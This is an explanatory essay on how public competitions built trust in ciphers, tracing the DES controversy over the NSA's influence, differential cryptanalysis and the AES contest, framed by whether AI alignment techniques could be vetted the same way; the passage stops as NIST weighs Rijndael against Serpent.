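# Open public competitions as a route to trusted cryptographic standards, and whether alignment techniques could be vetted the same way

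## What it means to trust a cipher

A cryptographic competition is a public contest for choosing the algorithms that protect data. Designers submit algorithms, outside researchers spend several years trying to break them, and the organiser standardises one or more of those that remain unbroken. A US agency adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001 after such a contest, and AES is now the most widely used cipher of its type. Bernstein (2024) noted in *Cryptographic competitions* that competitions are widely regarded as the safest way to select cryptographic algorithms, but he found surprisingly little literature comparing the risks of different selection processes.

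Developers of artificial intelligence have a similar problem. They rely on alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system pursue intended goals or for checking whether it does, and outsiders have few ways to tell whether these techniques work. One possible remedy is a public competition in which researchers attack them. How promising that is depends on what cryptographers have learned from such competitions, and therefore on what anyone can establish about a cipher.

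### Keys, rounds and hash functions

A cipher turns a readable message into gibberish that only someone with the key, a secret string of bits, can turn back. In a shared-key (or symmetric) cipher, the sender and the receiver hold the same key. A block cipher is a shared-key cipher that works on pieces of a fixed size. AES, for example, turns 128 bits of input into 128 bits of output, and each key matches inputs to outputs differently. For longer messages, software applies the block cipher repeatedly, following a rule called a mode of operation.

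Present is a small, simple block cipher for cheap devices. It encrypts 64 bits at a time, usually with an 80-bit key, in 31 rounds of three steps each. First, it combines the block with 64 bits derived from the key, flipping each bit of the block where the matching key bit is 1. Then it splits the block into 16 groups of four bits and replaces each group using a 16-entry table called an S-box, where 0000 becomes 1100, 0001 becomes 0101, and so on. Finally, it rearranges the bits so that the four bits from one lookup go into four different lookups in the next round. After the last round, it combines the block with bits derived from the key once more.

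Without the S-box, the cipher would be easy to break, because flipping and moving bits are linear operations. Anyone who knew one message and its encrypted form could work out the combined effect of the key and decrypt everything else encrypted with it. Repeating the rounds spreads the effect of each input bit, so that changing one bit can affect four bits after one round, 16 after two and all 64 after three. Further rounds make the relation between key, input and output more complex, but each one slows the cipher, so designers are under pressure to use fewer.

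A hash function has no key. It reduces an input of any length to a digest of fixed length, often 256 bits. Most hash functions also work by repeating a round. Software uses the digest as a fingerprint, for instance to check that nobody has altered a file. The fingerprint fails if someone can find a collision (two inputs with the same digest) or a preimage (an input that produces a given digest).

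An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form can, in principle, always break a shared-key cipher by trying every key until one fits. DES, the first cipher that the US government published, has 56-bit keys, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 million billion, possibilities. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would get through them in 2.3 years, and a thousand such machines would need 20 hours. Every added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 128-bit keys allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A trillion of the same machines running together would take about 11 billion years to try them all. For a hash function with a 256-bit digest, finding a preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, but finding a collision takes only about 2¹²⁸, since any matching pair among all the attempts will do.

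### What counts as a break

Cryptographers compare other attacks with these brute-force figures. A designer who claims 128 bits of security claims that no attack takes fewer than about 2¹²⁸ steps, and a break is a published attack that takes fewer steps than claimed. It may still need far too much computation to run. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how well AI models attack ciphers, gives the example of an attack with 2⁹⁰ steps on a scheme that claims 128 bits. That attack takes about 275 billion times fewer steps than claimed, yet a million of the machines above would need 39,000 years to run it. Cryptographers call this a theoretical break, as opposed to a practical break, which somebody can carry out. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), SIKE, a candidate in a US competition for algorithms that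 withstand quantum computers, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

Most published attacks on good ciphers work only against a weakened version. In a reduced-round attack, researchers remove some of the rounds and attack what is left, partly to develop methods that might eventually extend to the whole cipher and partly to estimate how soon that could happen. The gap between the full algorithm and the strongest version that someone has broken is its security margin. For AES with a 128-bit key, which has ten rounds, Fluri and colleagues listed best attacks of roughly 2¹⁶ steps on five rounds, 2⁴⁰ on six and 2¹⁰⁰ on seven. The first takes an instant and the second takes minutes, while the third is out of reach. The margin is therefore three rounds, and as these figures show, the difficulty can rise abruptly from one round to the next.

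Counting rounds is still a crude measure of security. An attack on Present reaches 29 of its 31 rounds, but it still takes a little under half as much computation as trying every key, and the attacker must hold the encrypted forms of about 95 per cent of all possible blocks. An attack can also become much faster without changing the margin. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had sped up the best attacks on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800, which leaves the margin at three rounds.

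What counts as a break is partly a matter of convention. A method from 2011 still tries every key of full AES, but it shares work between the trials and takes about 2¹²⁶ steps in total. It meets the literal definition of a break, yet hardly anyone regards AES as broken because of it.

An attacker can also do damage without ever learning the key, and so cryptographers need to define what winning means. They do it with a security game, a formal contest between a challenger, who holds the secrets, and an attacker. In one standard game the attacker tries to tell two encrypted messages apart:

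1. The challenger picks a random key and keeps it hidden.
2. The attacker may ask for the encryption of any messages he likes.
3. He then hands over two messages of equal length, say "attack" and "defend".
4. The challenger tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and returns the result.
5. The attacker, who may go on asking for encryptions, names the message he thinks it was.

If a system always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can ask for the encryption of "attack" in step 2, compare it with what comes back in step 4, and win every time without knowing the key. This is why real systems mix a fresh value into each encryption. Blind guessing wins half the games, so a single win doesn't show that an attack works. Fluri and colleagues played 20 games and accepted an attack only if it won at least 17, which a guesser would do in about one of every 800 sets of 20 games. In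 other games the attacker has to do something else, such as recover the key, forge a message or produce a collision, and a single success is enough because the challenger can check it directly.

The rules of a security game also fix what the attacker can see, but a real attacker may see more. A cipher that is secure in every game anyone has defined can therefore still leak information through the machine that runs it. Many AES programs, for example, look up table entries at positions that depend on the key, and the time this takes can reveal the key. Bernstein recalled that the AES literature had wrongly declared such lookups safe from timing attacks.

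### Why the evidence consists of failed attacks

One cipher, the one-time pad, has an unconditional proof of secrecy. It combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that this method is perfectly secure and that perfect secrecy always requires a key that long. This requirement rules out the one-time pad for most purposes, because people who could deliver such a long key in secret could often have delivered the message the same way.

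For a cipher with a short key, security can only mean that there is no feasible shortcut to finding the key, and nobody knows how to prove that. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) explained in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* that theoretical computer scientists lack the tools to prove that no efficient algorithm solves the relevant problems. All practical encryption schemes therefore rely on hardness assumptions that researchers believe but have not proved. The basic building block of these schemes is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Quanta Magazine reported that nobody has proved that any function now in use is one-way, or even that such functions exist.

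This is related to the best-known open question in computer science, P versus NP, which is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking a guessed key takes a single encryption, so if P equals NP, finding keys is also quick, in the technical sense that the time grows only as a fixed power of the key length. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, described the question as still open at the end of November 2026. They quoted the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who expects that a proof that P equals NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that AES is secure, because it would mean only that some problems have hard cases as they grow large, whereas a user of AES needs nearly every key to be hard to find at a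 length of exactly 128 bits.

Designers of public-key schemes, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a private one can decrypt, can narrow the doubt. They often prove that breaking the scheme would also require defeating a particular mathematical assumption, which cryptanalysts can then study by itself. Block ciphers and most hash functions do not allow such proofs. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) explains that the proofs need mathematical structure, which designers of symmetric algorithms try to eliminate because attackers can exploit it. Its cautionary example is VSH, a hash function with enough structure for a proof that collisions are hard to find, but whose preimages turned out not to be hard to find.

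The remaining evidence is the history of people trying to break the cipher. Aumasson estimated that the established designs had received thousands of hours of scrutiny, most of it unsuccessful "and therefore unpublished". This history is informative, but hard to weigh. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch considered why his field believed several unproved claims about how hard certain problems are. He wrote that many people's failure to find faster methods was "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". By the time he posted those lines, two years after drafting them, Anthropic and OpenAI had used AI to refute three of the claims.

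No cipher in use depended on the three refuted claims, and the refutations are narrower than they sound. One claim was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, and the same proportional loss would reduce a 128-bit cipher to 127.95 bits. Another was the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to satisfy a set of logical conditions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the algorithm refuting it is still far from fast and gives nothing new for several other famous hard problems. Still, researchers had believed these claims partly for the same reason they trust AES, and how strongly that reason supports a belief is partly a statistical question.

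### Publishing the algorithm and publishing the reasons

Failed attacks are weak evidence that a cipher is secure if the attackers did not know its design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, set out requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that security must depend only on keeping the key secret, not the design. Designs are hard to keep secret because armies lose equipment, employees change sides, and anyone can take software apart. A design may also take years to replace, while users can replace a key in a moment.

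Publishing an algorithm means publishing every step and constant so that others can run it and attack it, but the designers do not have to explain their choices. The S-box of AES, for example, is a table of 256 entries, and there are about 10⁵⁰⁷ ways to fill such a table using each value once. A researcher can test the published table for every weakness described in the literature, but the table alone does not show her why the designers chose it, or whether they knew of some property, good or bad, that the literature has yet to describe. To find out, she needs the designers to publish their design rationale, which is their own account of why each part and constant is as it is. DES fully satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, but its design rationale stayed secret.

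### Three questions in one word

People who call a cipher trusted may mean that the algorithm is strong, that nobody has planted a weakness in it, or simply that others are willing to use it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Cryptanalysts assess a cipher's strength by its key length, the best attacks found so far, and the security margin that remains. A cipher can be openly weak in this sense even if its underlying design is good. Anyone could see that a DES key had 56 bits, and Judson and Feigenbaum pointed to "export-grade" products, whose keys the law required to be short.

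A planted weakness, or back door, is a flaw that someone put into a design on purpose and can exploit. The suspicion arises because the agency that issues US encryption standards has long taken advice on cryptography from an agency with an interest in reading other people's messages. The first is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department and known until 1988 as the National Bureau of Standards (NBS). It sets the rules by which federal agencies encrypt unclassified data, and much of the world's industry follows them by choice. The second is the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and also protects the US government's own.

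The usual example is Dual EC DRBG, a generator of random-looking numbers that NIST included in a standard. Its steps and constants were public, but whoever produces a constant can withhold information about how they produced it. Judson and Feigenbaum judged it almost certain that someone had generated these constants maliciously, and the NSA is commonly believed to have held the back door. Years of failed attacks by outsiders are poor evidence against a flaw like this, because its author designed it to be invisible to anyone without that information.

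A cipher can fail to be adopted for reasons unrelated to how well it protects secrets. From 2015, Android required phones to encrypt their storage but exempted those on which AES ran too slowly, so the strength of AES did not help the owners of those phones. In Bernstein's account, encryption reached them from 2019, when Google introduced a different design that decrypted 112 megabytes a second on a cheap processor, compared with 20 for AES. Distrust can also prevent adoption. A bank in another country cannot repeat the cryptanalysis and may have good reason to be wary of the agency that issued the standard. If the bank accepts the cipher anyway, the standard has legitimacy. The bank will have based its decision largely on the procedure, especially who was allowed to attack the design and whether the people who chose it gave their reasons.

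## DES: a public standard with a secret design rationale

### How the cipher came about

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards began looking for a cipher that every federal agency could use for sensitive but unclassified data. Few people outside military and intelligence organisations knew how to design one. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the agency's own account of the project, Ruth Davis, who directed the Bureau's computing institute, asked the NSA to help evaluate submissions, then published a call for algorithms in May 1973. The Bureau intended to publish the algorithm, so submissions had to satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. Many people responded, but no algorithm met the criteria, so the Bureau repeated the call in August 1974.

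This time IBM submitted a cipher. The company's interest was commercial. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London had asked it how to protect the messages sent to the bank's cash dispensers. Horst Feistel, an IBM researcher, had designed a family of ciphers called Lucifer, and a team under Walter Tuchman was adapting it for banks.

Part of what followed stayed secret for three decades. In the 1990s, the NSA historian Thomas Johnson wrote a top-secret history of the agency. *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) made large parts of it public, after the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, requested them. According to Johnson's history, the first submissions were so disappointing that the NSA started designing a cipher itself. Then one of its officials learned of Tuchman's project, and the agency gave Tuchman a security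 clearance and worked with him on modifying Lucifer.

The Bureau published the proposed cipher on 17 March 1975, invited comments, held two workshops in 1976, and made DES an official standard in July 1977.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round splits the block into two 32-bit halves and uses one half and 48 bits of the key to compute a mask for the other. To make the mask, the cipher expands the half to 48 bits by repeating some of its bits, then combines the result with the key bits by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. It splits these 48 bits into eight groups of six and passes each group through its own S-box, which returns four bits. A fixed permutation then rearranges the 32 output bits to form the mask. The cipher XORs the mask into the other half, swaps the halves and begins the next round.

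The *Federal Register* published the DES algorithm, including the contents of its eight S-boxes, but not IBM's reasons for choosing them. IBM had changed the S-boxes during development on the NSA's advice. It had also settled on a 56-bit key, although one version of DES's predecessor, Lucifer, had a 128-bit key. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a key short enough for it to find by search, and some thought it had also hidden a weakness in the S-boxes.

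### The length of the key

Whitfield Diffie, who later helped to invent public-key cryptography, heard in the autumn of 1974 that Lucifer was about to become a national standard. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a standard it could not break, but would be badly embarrassed if anyone caught it endorsing a weak one. When the design appeared the following March, he thought the agency had got round this problem with a cipher that might itself be sound but had few enough keys to search. Diffie (1998) recalled in his *Foreword to Cracking DES* that he first guessed a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. In 1977 he and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a lower estimate of $20 million and a day.

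*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) summarised the calculation. A custom chip could test one key every microsecond, so a million chips could try every key in 20 hours. With the machine's cost spread over its life, each key would cost about $5,000 to find. The same machine would have needed less than five minutes to try every 48-bit key and seven months to try every 64-bit key.

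The Bureau devoted its first workshop, in August 1976, to the feasibility of such a machine. Its officials said that a search with their existing computers would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought that a special machine would take two to ten years to build, cost $10 million to $12 million, and need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that a machine able to try every key in a day could be built by 1990 for $72 million. At the second workshop, in September, another participant put the cost at $200 million and predicted that nobody would ever build it.

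*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the September meeting's conclusion that 56 bits was adequate for business use at the time, that a longer key would be safer, and that 48 bits was too short for most applications. The declassified history later revealed that the NSA had asked IBM to adopt a 48-bit key.

The Bureau promised to review the standard every five years. Critics replied that some data stays sensitive for longer, and that a widely used cipher is hard to replace. Tuchman and the Bureau both knew of a remedy, which was to encrypt each block three times with different keys, but according to NIST the Bureau did not stress this in its public response.

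### The contents of the S-boxes

The S-boxes were a natural place to look for a planted weakness, then usually called a trap door, because they are the only nonlinear part of DES. At the September workshop, one participant reported finding structure in them. He could not identify any resulting weakness, but he thought the structure might resemble the kind that would hide a trap door.

The designer agreed that the S-box tables were not random and said that random ones would have been less secure. He explained that his team had worked out its criteria independently, but that some of them coincided with classified ones and the team had agreed not to publish them. The team had spent 17 man-years on analysis without finding a shortcut. Tuchman also said at one of the workshops that he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement that was new to him. Some participants objected that a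 team that had discovered its criteria independently should be free to publish them. Another proposal was to combine S-boxes chosen separately by the Bureau, IBM and the IEEE, an engineers' association, presumably so that no single body could control the result. Most of those present accepted the designer's explanation, and the meeting favoured adopting the standard.

Suspicion grew outside the meeting, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the NSA, investigated. In its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the structure of the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Nearly all the scientists the committee consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. The committee also noted that the NSA had recommended DES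 to the Federal Reserve Board for transferring funds, which it would be very unlikely to have done if it thought others could easily break the cipher.

The finding on the S-boxes has held up well, but in 1978 it could not persuade anyone who distrusted the government. The full study was classified, and the summary did not describe the indirect assistance. The NSA's historian conceded that the finding "hardly quieted the academic uproar". To check the S-boxes, outsiders needed to know which attacks they were meant to resist, and the most important of these was still secret.

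### Following a difference through a cipher

That attack is differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has two messages encrypted under the same key and tracks their difference, meaning their XOR, through the rounds. This is useful because the key cancels out: XORing both messages with the same key bits changes each message but not the difference between them. Rearranging the bits moves the difference predictably. Only the S-boxes make the resulting difference uncertain, and some differences are more likely than others.

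The 16-entry S-box of Present, the small cipher described earlier, is a convenient example. There are eight pairs of inputs that differ only in the last bit:

| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0001 | 1100, 0101 | 1001 |
| 0010, 0011 | 0110, 1011 | 1101 |
| 0100, 0101 | 1001, 0000 | 1001 |
| 0110, 0111 | 1010, 1101 | 0111 |
| 1000, 1001 | 0011, 1110 | 1101 |
| 1010, 1011 | 1111, 1000 | 0111 |
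| 1100, 1101 | 0100, 0111 | 0011 |
| 1110, 1111 | 0001, 0010 | 0011 |

Two outputs could differ in 15 ways, but only four of these differences occur, each in two of the eight pairs. For example, an attacker who knows that the inputs differ by 0001 can predict an output difference of 0111 and be right a quarter of the time without knowing the key. Repeating the count for every other input difference gives the complete difference table of the S-box.

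He then links these predictions into a pattern across many rounds. The output difference in one round determines which S-boxes receive a difference in the next, and he looks up the most likely result for each. The probability of the whole pattern is approximately the product of the individual probabilities. If each round involves one S-box and the predicted result has a 1/4 chance, a pair follows a three-round pattern once in 64 tries and a twelve-round pattern once in about 17 million. In a well-designed cipher, the difference spreads to several S-boxes and the probability falls much faster.

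If a pattern has probability *p*, the attacker needs roughly 1/*p* pairs before he can expect one that follows it. The pairs must be chosen plaintexts, meaning that he picks pairs of messages with the right starting difference and gets the machine that holds the key to encrypt them.

A pair that follows the pattern reveals information about the key. Suppose that two known values, 0000 and 0001, are each XORed with the same four secret key bits and then passed through the S-box above, and that the outputs differ by 0111. The table shows that the values entering the S-box were either 0110 and 0111 or 1010 and 1011, which leaves four of the sixteen possible values for the key bits, namely 0110, 0111, 1010 and 1011. If a second pair, 0000 and 0100, gives an output difference of 1100, the values entering the S-box must have been 0010 and 0110, so the key bits are 0010 or 0110. Only 0110 is consistent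 with both pairs.

In DES the attacker can do this in the last round, because the encrypted blocks reveal the values that entered that round and the pattern gives the expected difference in the S-boxes' output. Pairs that did not follow the pattern yield wrong keys more or less at random, so with enough data the right key turns up most often.

### The attack on full DES

Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES in 1989 without saying how it worked. He and Eli Biham then published the method, and in 1992 they extended it to all 16 rounds. Until then, the best published shortcut had halved the work of a full key search.

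Their best pattern for DES involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. With a suitable input difference, the outputs of these S-boxes stay unchanged with probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, or about one chance in 234 for all three. When that happens, the next round receives no difference and doesn't lower the odds. Biham and Shamir found ways to avoid matching the pattern in the first and last rounds, so it had to hold for only twelve rounds, six of them with active S-boxes. The attack therefore needs about 234⁶ chosen plaintexts, which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, or 2⁴⁷. If the pattern had to hold for all 16 rounds, the attack would need about 2⁶³ and be slower than trying every key.

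The computation took about 2³⁷ steps, so this was a break by the usual definition. It was far from practical, because the attacker had to choose more than a thousand trillion bytes of text and obtain their encryption. A machine that encrypted a million blocks a second would have needed four and a half years to produce that much. The attack needed far less data with fewer rounds. On a personal computer, Biham and Shamir broke six-round DES in less than 0.3 seconds and eight-round DES in under two minutes.

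Biham and Shamir also attacked altered versions of DES. Versions with random S-boxes were very easy to break. Merely reordering the original S-boxes could reduce the data needed from 2⁴⁷ to 2³⁸ chosen plaintexts, and changing one entry in one S-box could make the attack easier. Other ciphers were much weaker against the attack. FEAL-8, which its Japanese designers had described as better than DES in several respects, needed about 128 chosen plaintexts. An eight-round version of Lucifer needed 24 pairs, while eight-round DES needed about 16,000 encrypted blocks. The DES S-boxes resisted the attack so well that their designers had probably known about it.

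### What IBM had known

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, confirmed that it was no coincidence. Don Coppersmith had been a member of the design team, and he disclosed that IBM had known the attack by 1974, under the name "T attack". He also published the criteria. Three of them show how the defence worked:

- For any input difference, no output difference may occur for more than eight of the 32 possible pairs, so a prediction about one S-box succeeds at most a quarter of the time.
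- If two inputs differ in a single bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. Together with rules for the permutation, this makes a small difference spread to other S-boxes.
- The designers had to choose and arrange the S-boxes so as to minimise the probability of the three-box pattern that Biham and Shamir later used.

Under the first rule alone, that pattern could have succeeded with a probability of 1 in 64 in each active round, and the attack on full DES would have needed about 2³⁶ chosen plaintexts. The last rule lowered the probability to 1 in 234, which multiplied the number of plaintexts needed by more than 2,000.

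According to Coppersmith, the team kept the criteria secret after discussions with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. He was defending his own work, but by then anyone could test the published S-boxes against the criteria, and Biham and Shamir had already measured how well the S-boxes performed. When the two asked him whether this was the strongest attack his team had known, he refused to say.

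The S-boxes offered less protection against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. The attacker looks for groups of input and output bits whose XORs agree noticeably more or less than half the time, and links these biases over the rounds. Coppersmith estimated that the attack needed about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis. It also worked with any messages the attacker happened to know, which are much easier to get than messages he has chosen.

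IBM had a rule against this kind of bias, but it covered only single output bits and not combinations of them. In the fifth S-box, the XOR of all four output bits equals the second input bit for only 12 of the 64 inputs, where 32 would be ideal. Coppersmith did not remember any rule that would have excluded this. De Meyer and Vaudenay, in *DES S-box Generator*, later showed that IBM could have done better. They wrote a program that finds complete sets of eight S-boxes which satisfy IBM's criteria and are all at least as resistant to linear attacks as the best of the original eight. It takes about a minute. (IBM had also wanted tables that needed few circuits on a 1974 chip, which may have limited its choice.)

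The public evidence does not show whether anyone at IBM or the NSA knew about linear cryptanalysis in 1974 and chose to leave DES weak against it. This weakness would have made a poor back door in any case, because the linear attack was much harder to carry out than a search for the key.

### The machine that found a key

Cryptographers kept refining the estimates for a search machine for two decades. In 1997 a group using computers all over the internet found a DES key in five months and won a prize offered by the company RSA. In early 1998 a second search took 39 days.

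The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then built a machine from custom chips in less than a year, for under $250,000. In July 1998, EFF announced that the machine had found the right key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second and covering about a quarter of the possibilities. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". By then NIST had begun the search that produced DES's successor, AES.

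Diffie and Hellman were right that a search was possible, but they were probably too optimistic about its cost in 1977. EFF's machine cost an eightieth as much as theirs and was about eleven times slower, so the price of a given speed had fallen only by a factor of about seven. Someone at the 1976 workshop had claimed that such costs would drop tenfold every five years, which would have brought a $20 million machine down to little more than $1,000 by 1998. Still, a government could have spent even $200 million, the most sceptical estimate from the workshops. EFF claimed only to have built the first *unclassified* machine.

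### What the NSA wanted

The declassified history contains evidence that the NSA both helped to protect users of DES and wanted to be able to read their messages. The agency had been divided over whether to assist the Bureau at all, because a good standard might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages it wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting telephone calls of the US government and defence companies on a large scale, and those who put protection first prevailed.

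The discussion then turned to limiting the damage. One influential standard might drive out its competitors and leave the NSA with fewer ciphers to worry about. According to the history, the agency asked whether a standard could withstand everything except a massive brute-force attack and yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" using sophisticated and expensive methods. The NSA helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes and block every attack except brute force. It also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

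In *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, Bernstein called this sabotage and contrasted it with what the public was told at the time. In 1978 Tuchman said that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". A year later the agency's director denied that it had intervened in the development of DES and tampered with the standard to weaken it, calling the allegation totally false. The history shows that the agency did intervene, and by pressing for 48 bits it was trying to weaken the cipher. But when Bernstein quoted the passage about the key, he left out the sentence before it, which describes how the NSA strengthened the algorithm and the S-boxes.

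The effort to strengthen DES's S-boxes was compatible with the effort to shorten its key. Strong S-boxes ruled out cheap attacks by criminals, companies and most foreign governments, while a short key left an expensive attack open to an agency with a very large budget. The evidence for the S-box effort is very good, since it includes experiments by outsiders with no reason to protect the NSA. The evidence for the effort to shorten the key is the agency's own history, written for readers with security clearances, but that history does not establish that the NSA ever searched for DES keys.

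The short key length of DES was public, unlike the planted weakness in Dual EC, so critics could object to it from the start, and they turned out to be right. Their suspicions about the S-boxes were wrong, but they had no good way to find that out while the design rationale was secret. Outsiders did not rediscover the attack that explained the S-box design until about 1990.

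## AES: how an open competition worked, and how its winner was chosen

### Why NIST looked for outside help

By the mid-1990s NIST needed a successor to DES, and the government's latest attempt to supply one was failing. In 1993 the government had announced SKIPJACK, a classified cipher with an 80-bit key, which came in a tamper-resistant chip that let officials with a court order read the user's messages. Critics objected that nobody could check a secret algorithm, so the government let five experts study it, including Walter Tuchman, who had led the team behind DES. They found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but Smid (2021) recalled in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that their review changed few minds.

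Miles Smid, who was responsible for the AES project at NIST, concluded that any cipher the government designed, evaluated and proposed by itself would meet the same resistance. NIST's cryptography group was also small, had generally relied on the NSA to judge the strength of algorithms, and had no money for outside research. Smid's team decided to hold a contest. The winner would gain the honour of designing a US standard, and the people who attacked the entries would get material for papers and dissertations, but nobody knew whether these rewards would be enough.

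The NSA did not object, but if it entered a cipher and won, outsiders might think the contest was rigged, and it chose not to enter. It was harder to decide what NIST should do if the NSA reported a classified weakness in a candidate, because NIST would have to reject the cipher without saying why. The two agencies discussed this and found no good answer, but according to Smid, the situation never arose. The NSA openly contributed hardware simulations of the finalists, which Weeks, Bean and colleagues published as *Hardware Performance Simulations of Round 2 Advanced Encryption Standard Algorithms*.

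### The rules and the timetable

NIST began by publishing draft requirements and asking for comments. 73 people attended a workshop on the requirements in April 1997. After two decades of argument over the DES key, NIST wanted somebody else to choose the key length, and the participants said that 128 and 256 bits should both be mandatory. In September, NIST issued the final call for block ciphers with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits.

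Each team had to submit a full specification, source code, and its own analysis of how well the cipher resisted known attacks. It also had to list every patent it knew of that might cover the cipher and provide written agreement that everyone could use the cipher without paying royalties if it won. NIST later warned that it might bring an antitrust case against anyone who kept quiet about a patent and then tried to enforce it against users of AES.

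The teams also explained where their tables came from, which IBM had not done for DES. Serpent's designers, for example, derived its S-boxes from those of DES by a fixed procedure, and Rijndael's designers computed theirs from a short algebraic formula. A reader can regenerate all 256 entries of Rijndael's table from the formula, so its designers had little room to hide anything in it. NIST's *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) noted that such a formula might conceivably help an attacker, but that it was at least visible to everyone.

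The main dates come from Smid's history and from NIST's *AES Development*:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | NIST announces the project and publishes draft criteria |
| September 1997 | Call for algorithms |
| June 1998 | Deadline; 21 entries arrive, of which 15 are complete |
| August 1998 | First conference, in California, with 200 people |
| March 1999 | Second conference, in Rome, with 180 people |
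| August 1999 | NIST names five finalists |
| April 2000 | Third conference, in New York, with 230 people |
| May 2000 | Public comments close |
| October 2000 | NIST selects Rijndael and publishes its reasons |
| February 2001 | Draft standard, open to comment for 90 days |
| November 2001 | AES becomes a federal standard, FIPS 197 |

Few academics had come to the 1997 workshop, so NIST held the three conferences alongside research meetings that cryptographers attended anyway. The submitters of the 15 candidates came from twelve countries.

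### Rivals as attackers

At the first conference, each team presented its cipher and took questions from competitors, some of whom proposed attacks on the spot. Bernstein counted five of the 15 candidates as publicly broken within twelve months. Two of them had very different flaws.

Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, has six rounds built like those of DES, each of which XORs a mask computed from one half of the block into the other. It splits a 128-bit key into two 64-bit parts, here called A and B, and uses them in the order A, A, B, B, A, A. An attacker who has about 2³³ messages with their encrypted forms can exploit this symmetry:

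1. He guesses A, which has 2⁶⁴ possible values.
2. He uses the guess to work forwards through the first two rounds and backwards through the last two. If it is right, he now has each block as it stood before and after the two middle rounds.
3. By XORing the halves he obtains the masks that the middle rounds produced, and he can see which half-block each mask came from. He does not need B for this.
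4. Both middle rounds use B, so the same half-block must always give the same mask. With 2³³ messages, some half-blocks almost certainly occur more than once. If their masks differ, his guess was wrong.

Testing every value of A on all the messages takes about 2⁹⁷ steps, and finding B afterwards takes at most another 2⁶⁴. The total is two billion times smaller than a search through 2¹²⁸ keys, though still far too large to carry out.

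The flaw in the Hasty Pudding Cipher (HPC) was that many of its keys were interchangeable. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) explains that one 128-bit key in 256 had about a billion (2³⁰) equivalents, which encrypted every message identically. Someone searching for such a key needs to find only one of the billion, which takes about 2⁹⁸ trials.

The other three ciphers were LOKI97, which could be broken using about 2⁵⁶ messages; FROG, in which about one key in a billion was weak; and DEAL, whose 192-bit keys gave no more protection than its 128-bit ones. Researchers with their own ciphers in the contest took part in at least four of the five attacks. Vincent Rijmen, one of the two designers of Rijndael, worked on the attacks against LOKI97 and HPC. Lars Knudsen of the Serpent team worked on those against LOKI97 and MAGENTA, and members of the Twofish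 team worked on those against FROG and MAGENTA.

Competitors have a motive to exaggerate each other's faults. Exaggeration does little harm when the claimed fault is an attack, because anyone can check it, and NIST verified the results on MAGENTA, LOKI97 and HPC. At the end of the Rome conference, attendees filled in a form on which ciphers should go forward. Each of the five broken ciphers received exactly one vote in favour and between 71 and 86 against. Rijndael, RC6, Twofish, MARS and Serpent had the largest majorities in favour. NIST treated the vote as unofficial, but it chose the same five as finalists.

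A lack of published attacks by rivals is harder to interpret when a cipher is unbroken. Every published attack on a version of Twofish changed only by removing rounds came from the Twofish team, which later withdrew one of its own claims. Either the design was very strong or it was so complicated that outsiders with limited time preferred other targets. NIST received criticism of Twofish for this complexity.

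### What "security first" meant

NIST had announced that security would be the most important criterion. Its choice of Rijndael over Serpent, which many regarded as the runner-up, shows how it applied that criterion.

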